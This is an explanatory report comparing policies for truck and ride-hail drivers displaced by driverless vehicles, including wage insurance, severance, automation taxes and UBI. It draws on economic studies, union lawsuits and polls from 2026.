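The US ran a wage insurance program within Trade Adjustment Assistance. It paid half the difference between a worker's old wage and new one for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job and earn no more than $50,000 in it. The two years began when they found work or when their unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first.

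Under those rules, the example driver would receive $7,000 a year and reach the $10,000 limit after about 17 months. If the driver took 18 months to find the job and unemployment benefits had run out after six, only 12 months of wage insurance would be left, worth $7,000. A driver of 49, the average age for truckers, would get nothing until turning 50.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to measure the program's effects. The researchers compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, in a sample of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. To remove the influence of other rules that change at 50, especially those for disability benefits, they subtracted the difference they found at the same age among workers who had been denied trade assistance.

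Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years. That advantage disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, or 26 percent, not counting the subsidy. Most of the gain came from starting work about three months sooner. The researchers found no sign that people had settled for worse jobs, and higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments more than covered the program's cost.

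A gain of $18,000 is surprisingly large when the average recipient claimed only about $5,600. A simpler comparison that leaves out the denied applicants also shows an increase, but a smaller one, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Earlier programs in Canada and Germany had little measurable effect. Few people took part in either, because Canada's program required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and Germany's required them to apply before starting the new job.

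For truckers, the program would pay for itself only if it got them back to work sooner. If the example driver returned three months earlier, the government could save $7,125 in unemployment benefits and collect perhaps $2,150 in tax on the extra wages, nearly enough to cover the $10,000. A driver who would have taken the delivery job immediately without the program would cost the government the full $10,000.

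The results could also be worse on a larger scale. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants had a subsidy. If delivery companies near a big trucking center cut their offers from $43,000 to $41,000, the subsidy would cover half of the cut for the driver until it ran out.

### Yang's tax on self-driving trucks

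Unlike wage insurance, severance pay also helps a driver who cannot find work, because its amount does not depend on what happens after the layoff. Many countries require employers to provide severance pay (Parsons, 2023, *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*).

Yang proposed funding severance for truckers with a tax on the profits of self-driving trucks. His campaign promised truckers "significant sums," according to FreightWaves' *Yang would anoint 'trucking czar' if elected president*. Giving a year's pay of $57,000 to each of the 294,000 drivers Viscelli counts as at risk would cost $16.8 billion, a tenth of the $168 billion that automated freight might save each year.

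A tax on profits could leave the fund empty when the first layoffs came, because competition could force companies to pass much of the savings to customers, and a company might lose money for years while it expanded. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Andrew Yang Wants a 'Trucking Czar' in the White House* (2019) describes the tax differently, as a levy on fleets that lay off drivers and switch to autonomous trucks. That version would not apply to a new company that never employed drivers but took business from companies that did. It would also reward carriers for letting drivers quit instead of laying them off.

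A charge per mile, modeled on the container royalty, would work better than either. If 147,000 driverless trucks each ran 200,000 miles a year and together replaced 294,000 drivers, a charge of 10 cents a mile would raise $2.9 billion a year, or $10,000 for each displaced driver. It would raise money from the first trip, whether or not anyone made a profit. Freight customers would probably pay most of it.

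The next table compares the payments over ten years. A driver who takes the delivery job loses $105,000 in the middle estimate, and one who never works again loses $570,000.

| Payment | Driver takes the delivery job | Driver never works again |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance under the federal rules | $10,000 | $0 |
| Half the wage gap for ten years, no cap | $52,500 | $0 |
| Severance of one year's old pay | $57,000 | $57,000 |
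| Guarantee of the old full-time pay | $105,000 | $570,000 |

The last row assumes that the guarantee would top up wages from any employer. The driver would then gain nothing from taking the delivery job, so the government would need a rule like the dockworkers' penalty for refusing work.

### Proving that a machine took the job

Yang's severance would go to drivers replaced by automation, so someone would have to identify them. Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how difficult this can be. Hyman and colleagues point out that its investigators could demand confidential company records but still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

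Trucking would produce many unclear cases. A carrier with 200 drivers might go bankrupt after losing its largest customer to a cheaper driverless rival in the same year that demand for freight fell. Either event alone could have bankrupted it. And if a carrier cut jobs by not replacing drivers who quit, there would be no layoff to investigate.

A UBI avoids this problem because nobody has to prove why they lost work, but the dockworkers' guarantee mostly avoided it too. A man qualified through his past hours, regardless of whether containers or a slow season had left him without work. Congress could likewise cover every long-haul driver who is laid off after, say, three years in the occupation. If this brought in 10,000 people a year who would have lost their jobs even without automation, wage insurance of $10,000 each would cost an extra $100 million a year, a small price for not having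 to investigate each layoff.

### The people a targeted payment misses

That rule would still not help platform drivers, who have no layoff to report. If a driver's annual earnings fell from $40,000 to $36,000, wage insurance could pay half the difference, or $2,000, but it would pay the same to someone who had chosen to drive less. The program could instead use the apps' records to compare hourly earnings, although waiting time and work for several apps would complicate the calculation, whereas a UBI would not require any information about layoffs, earnings or hours.

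Owner-operators would be easier to include because tax returns show their income, but neither a payment of half their wage gap nor a UBI would let them repay a truck loan quickly. The government could help them more by offering to buy their trucks at a set price.

Any program for displaced workers also misses people who would have entered the occupation later. New York closed its register of dockworkers to newcomers as part of the 1964 deal, so sons could no longer follow their fathers onto the docks. DiFazio calls the result "an industry without new workers." This loss can be small. When telephone exchanges were automated, the young women who would have become operators mostly found other work. But young people in rural towns may have fewer choices. A UBI would pay them, as well as the diner cook who loses shifts when truckers stop coming.

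Other displaced workers could fairly object to special treatment for truckers. One defense is that the government chooses to allow driverless trucks on public roads, much as it chooses to open the country to imports, and should compensate people whom its decision harms. But a bookkeeper replaced by software may lose just as much pay, even though the software needed no government approval. *The Case for Wage Insurance* (LaLonde, 2007) recommends rethinking trade-based aid to help workers who lose long-held jobs. Insuring all such workers, whatever the cause of their job loss, would remove this unfairness and the need to prove that automation was responsible. A UBI would do the same.

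### Bargaining power

The dockworkers' success depended on advantages that truckers lack. Every container had to pass through a port, and one union could close the ports from Maine to Texas. The protected group was small enough for employers to buy its cooperation. More than two million truckers work for thousands of companies, and many change employers within a year. A developer of driverless trucks can enter the business without hiring or bargaining with any of them.

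Truckers are therefore unlikely to win a similar guarantee from employers across the industry. Congress would have to fund a public scheme through a charge on driverless trucks or other tax revenue. It would also have to pass a UBI, along with much larger taxes to fund it.

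## Comparing the policies at equal cost

A fair comparison gives every policy the same amount to spend, because a policy can look generous just because its budget is large. Suppose Congress set aside $10,000 for each of the 294,000 drivers whose jobs Viscelli thought were at risk, or about $2.9 billion in all. That would pay each driver the maximum under the old federal wage insurance rules. The same money could instead cover a year of guaranteed work for about 44,000 people, at the American plan's cost per job, or a UBI of $11 for every adult.

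The comparison also has to include taxes and the effects on other people's wages. If 20,000 truckers retrained as air-conditioning mechanics, for example, existing mechanics would face more competition, while the truckers who kept driving would face less. Trials and program evaluations mostly miss these effects, so economists study them with general equilibrium models, in which wages, employment, investment and taxes all adjust to one another.

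### Five policies on one budget

Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2021), in *The Macroeconomics of Automation*, built such a model of the 2017 US economy. About a third of its adults are graduates, who do professional and managerial work and own all the companies. The rest have no savings. They can do routine work, such as factory and office jobs, or lower-paid service work, and they differ in how good they are at each. They can also stop working and live on government transfers worth about a quarter of the average wage.

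Every policy costs the equivalent of a one-time payment of 3.4 percent of GDP, funded by a tax on graduates' earnings. One program trains everybody outside the workforce for manual service jobs. Another gives routine workers the equivalent of four years of college, but this program costs so much more per person that it can take only a fifteenth as many people. The other three policies spread the money over time.

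| Policy | Output | Average welfare | Welfare of routine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining non-workers for service jobs | +0.72% | +0.06% | −0.20% |
| College-level retraining | +0.44% | +0.14% | +1.38% |
| UBI | −0.24% | +0.17% | +0.32% |
| Larger transfers to non-workers | −0.46% | +0.33% | +0.56% |
| Tax cut for workers without degrees | 0.00% | +0.10% | +0.46% |

Welfare here means the percentage change in spending that a person would value as much as the policy, so it includes the benefit of working less. Excluding the tax cut, the ranking of policies by average welfare is the reverse of their ranking by output. Retraining raises output because more people work or do more productive jobs. The UBI and the transfers lower output because some people stop working and graduates work fewer hours in response to higher taxes.

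But the welfare average gives everyone's percentage change equal weight. A hundred dollars is a much larger percentage change for someone living on transfers than for a manager, so moving money from graduates to non-workers raises the average even as output falls. A government would choose retraining if it cared only about total production and transfers if it cared most about the poorest, but the model can't be used to determine which priority is right.

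Training non-workers also hurts people who were already badly paid, because those who complete the program compete with existing cleaners and cooks for jobs. Pay for a given amount of service work falls by about 2.2 percent, and the existing workers' welfare by about 2.3 percent. College graduates gain 1.1 percent, partly because their companies earn more and the government eventually pays fewer transfers and can cut their taxes.

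For both retraining results, Jaimovich and colleagues assumed that the new skills last forever. When they instead let skills fade by 15 percent a year, a rate based on Hyman's study of displaced workers, average welfare fell by 0.16 percent under the service training and 0.13 percent under the college-level program. Their figure for the productivity gain from service training also comes from Hyman, whose estimates are probably too high.

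The UBI in this comparison is tiny. Its budget is 0.13 percent of GDP a year, or about $140 per adult today, and it raises graduates' tax rate from 26.7 to about 27.4 percent. Yang's $12,000 a year is about 85 times as much. Raising the tax rate by 85 times as much would bring it to about 85 percent, even if nobody worked less as a result. The damage from a tax usually grows faster than its rate, so a full-sized UBI would do worse for its cost than the small one in the table.

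### Truckers in the model

Jaimovich and colleagues classify all transportation jobs as routine work, including trucking and delivery driving. In their model, the example driver who moves from a $57,000 trucking job to a $43,000 delivery job has therefore not changed occupation.

College-level retraining looks by far the best policy for routine workers, although few of them go to college and only about one in 75 ends up in a graduate job. The others gain because their pay rises by almost 2 percent, as fewer people compete for routine work and the extra graduates make that work more valuable. Similarly, helping some truck drivers leave the industry could protect the wages of those who stay.

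For an individual driver, the college result is too optimistic. The model's workers live forever, so a degree has unlimited time to pay off. A driver who started college at 49 and graduated at 53 would have perhaps 12 or 14 working years left.

The model has no job guarantee, and adding one would make little sense because anyone in the model who wants work finds it immediately at the going wage. For the same reason, the model can't reproduce the main effect wage insurance had in practice, which was to get people back to work sooner. The comparison is useful for its taxes and wage effects, but it leaves out the months a laid-off driver might spend looking for a job.

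### Layoffs and lost customers

Jaimovich and colleagues assume that companies automate when it is profitable. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competing companies will automate more than is good even for themselves. They describe an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose a worker earns $57,000 and a machine can do the job for 30 percent of that. Replacing the worker saves the firm $39,900 a year. If a new job or benefits replace 30 percent of the lost wage, the worker's income also falls by $39,900. If the worker used to spend half of every dollar on the industry's product, the industry loses $19,950 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that made the layoff loses only $1,995 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $17,955.

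Every firm has the same incentive, so they all automate too much, even if they can see exactly what will happen. Let *ℓ* be the spending lost per job, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a measure of how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. The excess, as a share of all jobs, is

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

A monopoly has no excess automation, because it bears the whole loss in sales itself. The excess grows with the number of competitors. With very many firms and *k* equal to the annual wage, the figures above imply that firms automate 70 percent of jobs, when 35 percent would maximize their combined profits.

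A UBI raises firms' total sales but does not change their incentive to automate, because workers receive it both before and after a layoff. Severance pay and wage insurance go only to people who have lost jobs, so they replace some of the spending that would otherwise have disappeared. Raising income replacement from 30 to 65 percent halves excess automation, from 35 percentage points to 17.5. Retraining has the same effect if it leads to better pay. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too slowly.

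In this model, a tax on each automated job would be a complete remedy if it equaled the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, which is $17,955 a year with ten firms. A tax on profits would not work, because it takes the same fraction of profit however many people a firm lays off. Yang's proposed tax on the profits of self-driving trucks could therefore raise money for severance without slowing the layoffs. A charge per mile could raise the money and also slow the layoffs.

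### Why freight is different

The result depends heavily on workers buying what their own industry sells. Truckers buy freight only indirectly, through the price of other goods. If 3 cents of every dollar they earned went to freight, each layoff would cost the industry about $1,200 in sales, not $19,950. Carriers would then automate 70 percent of jobs when 68 percent would be best for them. For a truck that replaces two drivers and runs 200,000 miles a year, the corrective tax would be 1.2 cents a mile. A charge of 10 cents a mile, like the one modeled on the dockworkers' container royalty, would have to be justified as a way to fund compensation.

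Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also hold each firm's output fixed. When they let machines produce more, the price falls in proportion, so customers spend no more than before. But cheaper trucking would attract more freight. If rates fell by 20 percent and shippers sent 30 percent more by truck, carriers' revenue would rise by 4 percent, and they would avoid the trap. Drivers would gain little from this growth, because machines would do most of the extra driving.

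A deeper problem is that the benchmark for the "right" amount of automation is the amount that maximizes the firms' combined profits, which is also what a cartel would choose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that giving weight to workers' income would justify even less automation, but neither version counts lower prices as a benefit to customers. They acknowledge that their measure understates what people gain from cheaper output. This leaves out one of the main benefits of automating freight, where competition would probably lead firms to pass much of the savings on to customers.

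They argue that looking at one industry understates the harm, because laid-off workers also buy less from every other industry, such as the highway diners where truckers eat. But the wages that truckers no longer earn stay in the economy. Albrecht makes this point about software in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*: a supplier's lost revenue is also a saving for its customers. Total spending falls only if the people who end up with the money spend less of it than the drivers did. Shoppers who pay less for groceries will spend most of the difference, though probably not at the same diner. Wealthy owners would save more of it, so the argument is stronger where a few companies keep the gains.

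### Slower automation for workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) makes another argument for an automation tax, one that does not require truckers to buy freight. Displaced workers' earnings drop and later partly recover. A worker who expected this would want to borrow to get through the bad years, but people who have just lost a job often can't, so a dollar now is worth far more to them than a dollar in ten years. Companies ignore this and discount future profits at ordinary interest rates, so they automate too fast.

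In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the US economy, the best response is a temporary tax on investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to nearly 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With it, the economy takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway through the transition to automation. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent in welfare, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent, but the estimate in an earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), was 4 percent, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also calculate temporary taxes on technologies that replace routine jobs.

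This argument applies to the example driver in the middle estimate, where the annual loss narrows from $14,000 to $7,000. It does not apply to a driver whose pay never recovers, because that driver has no better-paid years to borrow against. Slower automation would still help that driver by postponing the loss, but the case for it would then rest on fairness.

A 5 percent tax would also barely slow the adoption of driverless trucks. It would add $5,000 to the $100,000 cost of equipping each truck. A truck that replaces two drivers saves up to $114,000 a year in wages, so the equipment would take a little over two weeks longer to pay for itself. Slowing adoption noticeably would require a much larger tax or a legal limit on the number of driverless trucks.

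Paying the workers looks more practical when only truckers are involved. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to give the average automated worker about $19,000 to match the benefit of their tax on automation. They consider that benefit expensive to replicate with cash, since more than half the workforce in their model is in occupations that are automated and the payments would cost about $1.1 trillion. The same payment to 294,000 truckers would cost $5.6 billion. If transfers could remove the borrowing problem completely, Beraja and Zorzi's argument for the tax would no longer hold.

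Some economists find no case for a special tax on robots. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, ask what workers would choose if they were the majority and controlled policy. During the shift to automation, workers would lower taxes on capital and accept smaller transfers, because faster investment would raise their wages later. In the long run they would tax capital more heavily than wages to fund a partial UBI, but they would not tax robots at a higher rate than other capital. Compared with leaving taxes unchanged, this policy raises workers' welfare by 0.7 percent and business owners' by 21.6 percent.

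The disagreement comes partly from how each model treats job loss. In Atolia and colleagues' model, workers move freely between tasks, so nobody spends years in a worse job while others keep their old pay. This assumption is a poor fit for a middle-aged trucker in a rural area.

### How much work remains

Most of these models describe economies in which people still live mainly on wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares that situation with more complete automation. As long as machines need people for some essential tasks, labor stays scarce and keeps a stable share of income in the long run. Once machines can do every essential task, labor's share falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital.

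At that point the alternatives to a UBI stop working. There are no jobs to retrain people for and no new wages for wage insurance to top up, and a payment limited to displaced workers would go to almost everyone anyway. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) sets out a similar sequence without a formal model. It suggests wage insurance, reskilling and perhaps job guarantees in the near term, and a basic income or shared ownership of capital much later.

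The UBI would also need different funding. An equal payment leaves the dollar gaps between people unchanged, so Growiec and colleagues stress that its effect on inequality depends on the tax that funds it. Suppose the US economy still produced $29 trillion a year but wages had halved, from $13 trillion to $6.5 trillion. Funding a $12,000 UBI would then require a 50 percent tax on earnings or a tax of about 11 percent on all income, including profits. Growiec and colleagues favor either a UBI funded by taxes on capital, which would grow with capital income, or "universal basic capital," which gives everyone a share of capital that they cannot sell.

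Taxing capital is harder when its owners are abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as the UK that imports its AI. In the simulation, much of the lasting gain goes to foreign owners as license fees, and taxes on corporate profits or robots largely miss it. A tax on the fees, or on revenue earned inside the country, captures more of it. London could face this problem if self-driving taxis there run on foreign software. Wossnig also finds that government debt can grow out of control if a government promises a UBI without an adequate tax base.

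While most people still work, the models support directing money to those who have lost work. In Jaimovich and colleagues' comparison, transfers to non-workers raise average welfare about twice as much as a UBI with the same budget. Replacing lost wages reduces excess automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but a UBI does not. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, early payments reach workers when they most need the money. Who gains in these models also depends on who pays the tax, whether or not much work remains.

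The case for an automation tax is less certain because it depends on whether displaced workers can borrow or move easily to other jobs, and on who receives the savings from automation. Retraining works only if enough good jobs remain to train for. The case for paying everyone becomes strong only when most people can no longer earn a living from work. Driving accounts for about 3 percent of the country's jobs, so automating it could not cause that alone.

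## Judging whether a policy can pass and last

Drivers and their unions will fight over which policy a government adopts, whereas in economic models it can adopt whichever works best. Few drivers or unions have asked for cash. When Andrew Yang was running for president in 2019, many truckers did not even believe their jobs were in danger.

Business Insider's *Andrew Yang is promising to save truck drivers from their demise* describes dozens of drivers who thought their work was too complicated to automate. One, who hauled goods on open flatbed trailers, pointed out that a self-driving truck would still need somebody to uncover and unstrap the load. Another, with 42 years on the road, doubted that a computer could get 40 tons over the Rockies in a blizzard. The flatbed driver had the better argument, because driverless trucks can eliminate jobs on routes like Dallas to Houston even if they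 never cross the Rockies in winter.

A smaller group took the threat seriously, protesting in Missouri that August and planning a convoy to Washington for October. But even worried truckers did not necessarily want Yang's UBI. Daniel McCreary, who hauled chicken feed in Maryland and was growing uneasy about self-driving trucks, thought a UBI favored billionaires and wanted companies to pay better wages instead. Yang had some fans among truckers, but he said he wasn't much concerned with convincing the rest. He also noted that 87 percent of truckers did not belong to a union, so union demands are not necessarily those of most truckers.

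### Campaigns against driverless vehicles

By 2026 unions were trying to keep autonomous trucks off the road. In April California lifted its ban on testing autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. On August 5 Teamsters California (2026) announced that it was suing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to have the new rules repealed. Popa (2026) explains in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the case is mainly about procedure. The union argues that the department avoided its duty to study the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. Days later the department gave Aurora and Kodiak the first permits, which require a safety driver at the wheel.

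If the union wins on those grounds, the department could do the study and then issue similar rules, so the suit may delay the trucks without stopping them.

Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, puts the union's estimate of the jobs at stake at around 400,000, but Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) puts it at 200,000. California has about a ninth of the country's people, and a ninth of all heavy-truck drivers would be about 250,000, so the higher figure would have to include van drivers or people who do not drive at all. Even 200,000 would be two-thirds of the jobs Viscelli thought were at risk nationwide.

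Minneapolis considered a different kind of barrier, an ordinance requiring a licensed driver in every robotaxi as a "safety monitor" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The monitor would have the steering and brakes within reach and earn at least the minimum wage. No other American city had proposed anything similar. Waymo had begun testing in the area with fewer than ten cars, all with drivers in the front seat, so the council was acting before any local driver had lost a fare to a robotaxi.

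The Minneapolis City Council passed the ordinance on October 1, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto the next day, as Longworth (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. Frey called the measure a back-door ban. Two weeks later, its supporters got seven of the nine votes they needed to override him, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026), and they promised to try again. Neighboring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study possible rules, including protections for workers.

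Opponents have had more success in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal in February to expand automated vehicles beyond New York City. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, app drivers rallied in October with transit workers and Teamsters to ask the city to preserve their jobs. One of the app drivers had driven a cab until Uber took the business (Wilkins, 2026, *After Uber Destroyed Taxi Cabs, Drivers Now Face the Existential Threat*).

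At its June conference, the GMB, a large general union in Britain, voted to press for laws protecting taxi and private-hire drivers from job losses and lower earnings. It also wants a fund for workers displaced by automated vehicles, paid for by a levy on the vehicles' operators, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). This resembles the severance fund that Yang proposed for truckers. The demands in these campaigns do not include a UBI.

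### Why drivers may prefer a ban to a payment

A ban that works would spare the example driver the entire $105,000 loss in the middle ten-year estimate. The old federal wage insurance would replace only $10,000 of that loss, and a year's severance pay would replace $57,000. Even if a union only delayed driverless trucks for five years, a 60-year-old driver who planned to retire at 65 would avoid losing about $62,000.

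But a ban is an expensive way to protect that income. A driverless truck that replaces two drivers saves up to $114,000 a year in wages. The equipment costs $100,000, or about $11,000 a year over a tractor's nine-year life, which leaves a saving of about $51,000 a year for each driver replaced. Each driver loses at most $14,000 a year. The trucking company could cover that whole loss and still keep most of the saving, so neither side would be worse off than under a ban.

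Drivers have good reason to doubt that they would ever receive promised cash transfers. Their bargaining power is greatest before driverless trucks arrive, because a strike puts no pressure on companies that no longer need drivers. A later Congress can then let the payments lapse, as Congress did with Trade Adjustment Assistance. East Coast dockworkers, who once accepted machines in return for a guaranteed income, chose in their latest contract to keep a ban on fully automated equipment.

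A union also has its own interests. Members who take compensation and leave the occupation stop paying dues, while a ban keeps them in the union.

For platform drivers, who can't prove they were laid off, the Minneapolis rule might have been better than compensation. Suppose a monitor earned $16 an hour. Platform drivers average $24.41 an hour before expenses, or about $16 if they spend a third of it on the car. The monitor would earn about as much without having to own a car.

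### What blocking costs other people

Passengers would bear much of the cost of that rule. If a robotaxi made two trips an hour, a monitor costing $16 an hour would add $8 to the cost of each trip, about half the median fare in San Francisco. That added cost might well have made the ordinance a "de facto ban," as Waymo's local policy manager called it.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, makes a broader complaint in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026). It praises the union's history of adapting to new technology and calls the California suit obstructionist. But the comparison with the past is unfair to today's drivers. When trucks replaced horses, the men who drove the horses could learn to drive trucks, whereas a driverless truck is designed to need no driver.

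Blocking driverless vehicles could also lead to more road deaths. Rogelberg cites a July study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's vehicles had a lower crash rate than cars with human drivers. Unions reply that the vehicles cannot cope with severe weather, road hazards and disrupted traffic. They have some evidence for the last point. During a power outage in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets and the company had to suspend service.

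The study covers Waymo's vehicles, so it provides little evidence about heavy trucks. Crashes involving large trucks kill roughly 5,000 people a year in the US. If driverless trucks took over a tenth of that traffic and had a quarter fewer fatal crashes, each year of delay would mean about 125 more deaths. If they were more dangerous, delay would save lives. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that driverless trucks will have to drive a very long way before anyone can be sure whether they are safer.

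In a Pew Research Center poll from February 2026, 71 percent of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. That gives unions a popular argument against the vehicles that is unrelated to jobs.

### What unemployed people and the public want

The best evidence on whether people who have lost jobs would prefer work or cash comes from Austria. Lehner analyzed a telephone survey of 1,215 people without work, conducted in five languages between May and July 2021. Interviewers described a guaranteed job in local nonprofit work for anyone unemployed for more than a year, and a guaranteed income for everybody. Each respondent heard the same monthly payment for both policies, chosen at random from three amounts. The lowest was about equal to the average unemployment benefit, and the highest was more than what a third of Austrian workers earned.

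| Monthly payment | Support guaranteed jobs | Support guaranteed income | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| €1,500 | 88% | 63% | 69% |
| €2,000 | 91% | 71% | 84% |

Hardly anyone supported the guaranteed income but opposed the jobs. That does not prove that people prefer to work for their money, because the income would have replaced existing social benefits, while the jobs would have come on top of them. Some respondents may have rejected the cash because they feared losing more than they would gain. The interviewers also did not mention the taxes that either policy would require.

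Pay affected people's willingness to take a guaranteed job more than their support for the policy. When the pay was €1,000, many respondents liked the idea of guaranteed jobs for others but would not have taken one. The example driver might feel the same about a guaranteed job at $15 an hour, which over six months would pay only $1,350 more than unemployment insurance at half the old wage. People who had held more prestigious jobs or received higher benefits were also less willing to take one.

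Unemployed people probably support both policies more than the rest of the public does. In 2016, 46 percent of Austrians supported a basic income, below the 62 percent average in Lehner's survey.

In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang (2019) gave American workers information about automation. It convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. This is discouraging for advocates who hope that warnings about automated trucks will build support for cash transfers. However, people who actually lose a job may react more strongly than people who read about the risk.

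### Money without work

The most prominent US critic of a UBI as a response to AI in 2026 is a Democrat, Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary under President Biden. She called it a "cop out" in an April interview, according to Axios' *Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run* (2026), and predicted social upheaval if "everybody stays home doing nothing all day and gets paid by the government." She expects many layoffs within two to five years, so she disagrees with UBI supporters more about the remedy than about the danger. *Joe Biden* (Abramson, 2017) reported that Biden had criticized the idea years earlier.

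This objection rests on the principle of reciprocity, that people who can contribute should do so in return for public support. The Washington Examiner's *Universal basic income is the wrong response to AI* describes this as a duty to oneself, one's family and the community. Its example is a mother of eight who worked less and watched more movies after joining a cash trial.

Supporters usually answer with the trial results. In the OpenResearch trial, only about one recipient in 25 was out of work because of the cash. This does not answer the moral objection, because anyone who thinks it is wrong to pay people who choose not to work will object to paying even a few.

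Santens, replying to Raimondo in 2026, argues instead that everyone helped to train AI models with their work and words, so a basic income is a return on something people already own. He also values the power it would give workers to refuse bad jobs, which he thinks is what opponents really fear. The ownership argument is less convincing for trucks than for chatbots, because most Americans contributed little to training driverless trucks. But the public does own the highways and could charge driverless trucks for using them.

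Reciprocity is a much weaker objection to paying displaced drivers than to a UBI. A trucker who has driven for 25 years has already contributed, and severance pay or wage insurance can require a work record. Raimondo opposes a UBI, but her organization plans to test wage insurance, so she does not oppose all cash transfers.

### Taxes, budgets and dependence

The cost of a UBI makes it hard to win support even from people who would eventually benefit. Under the 25 percent earnings tax, the example driver would lose $2,250 a year while working at the old wage and gain $1,250 a year after being displaced. Politicians would be asking truckers to vote for a tax increase years before most truckers expected to lose their jobs.

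Bandoch and Corinth (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, urge the new Democratic Congress to reject a universal basic income because it would cost trillions and revive inflation. Whether it would raise inflation depends on how the government funds it. Borrowing $3 trillion a year and handing it out would probably raise prices, while collecting the same amount in taxes would change total spending much less. But a 10 percent value-added tax could itself raise prices by up to 10 percent, and voters surveyed just before the November election ranked the economy and the cost of living well ahead of every other issue.

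Alex Bores's "AI Dividend" is partly meant to avoid a general tax increase. According to Semafor, he would fund it with a tax on AI usage and with government stakes in leading AI companies. This creates another risk for recipients, whose income would depend on the profits and share prices of a few firms. The government would also have a financial reason to be lenient with companies it is supposed to regulate.

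Payments from a public budget can also be cut. Politicians in Alaska set the state's dividend each year, and it fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. A cut of the same proportion would reduce a $12,000 UBI to about $3,700. A driver who had stopped working because of the UBI could not manage on that, though someone who had used it to supplement a delivery wage could.

### Whether the promise of cash weakens resistance

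Some critics on the left object that technology executives use a UBI to make job losses sound acceptable. The New Republic reports that the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu predicted "radical abundance" that could support laid-off workers through a basic income, then said he was too busy to answer questions about it. An opinion column carried by ArcaMax argues that cash proposals treat mass unemployment as inevitable, when the country could build an economy with a place for everyone.

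The objection is reasonable as a warning about promises, because an executive who predicts that the government will look after displaced workers has not committed the company to anything. But there is little sign that such predictions have pacified drivers, who were suing and rallying in 2026 after more than a decade of them.

Actual payments can reduce resistance, as when the dockworkers agreed to smaller gangs in return for their guarantee. Buying drivers' consent in this way is good if the technology is beneficial, for example if driverless trucks are safe and make goods cheaper. A regular income could also make resistance easier, because workers who have one can afford a longer strike. The GMB sees no conflict between compensation and legal protection, and its levy would slow automation slightly as well as pay for its effects.

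### Which programs survive

Supporters of universal programs often argue that they last because everyone has a reason to defend them. Alaska is their best American example. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* points out that the state has paid its dividend since 1982, through many changes of government. Universality has protected the program's existence better than it has protected the size of the payment. Alaskans pay no income tax to fund the dividend, so a national UBI would have more opponents.

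Small programs are easier to start but have fewer defenders. Trade Adjustment Assistance closed to new workers in 2022 with little public outcry, partly because most Americans had never used it. Guaranteed-income pilots have been even more vulnerable. Iowa outlawed local programs in 2024 and ended a pilot called UpLift, and Santens lists South Dakota, Idaho, Arkansas and Texas as states that have passed bans or tried to. He argues that politicians ban such programs because they work, but legislators also ban things they consider wasteful or unfair.

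Some targeted programs have lasted for generations. Unemployment insurance dates from 1935, and the earned income tax credit, which supplements low wages, dates from 1975. Both are tied to work, which protects them from the reciprocity objection. Unemployment insurance also covers most employees, though it pays few of them at any one time, and many can imagine needing it. Insurance for everyone who loses a long-held job would share those advantages, but a fund only for truckers would not. The fund's constituency would also shrink as former drivers retired.

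The US came closest to a national guaranteed income under President Nixon. Stanford HAI calls his plan a version of UBI that Congress almost passed, but it covered only families and included work requirements, and it failed even with those concessions.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

Congress has not created a cash payment for workers displaced by AI. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Gina Raimondo told a Harvard audience that month that she had "almost no confidence" in federal action before a massive crisis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Truckers could lose their jobs gradually, over a decade or more, without causing such a crisis.

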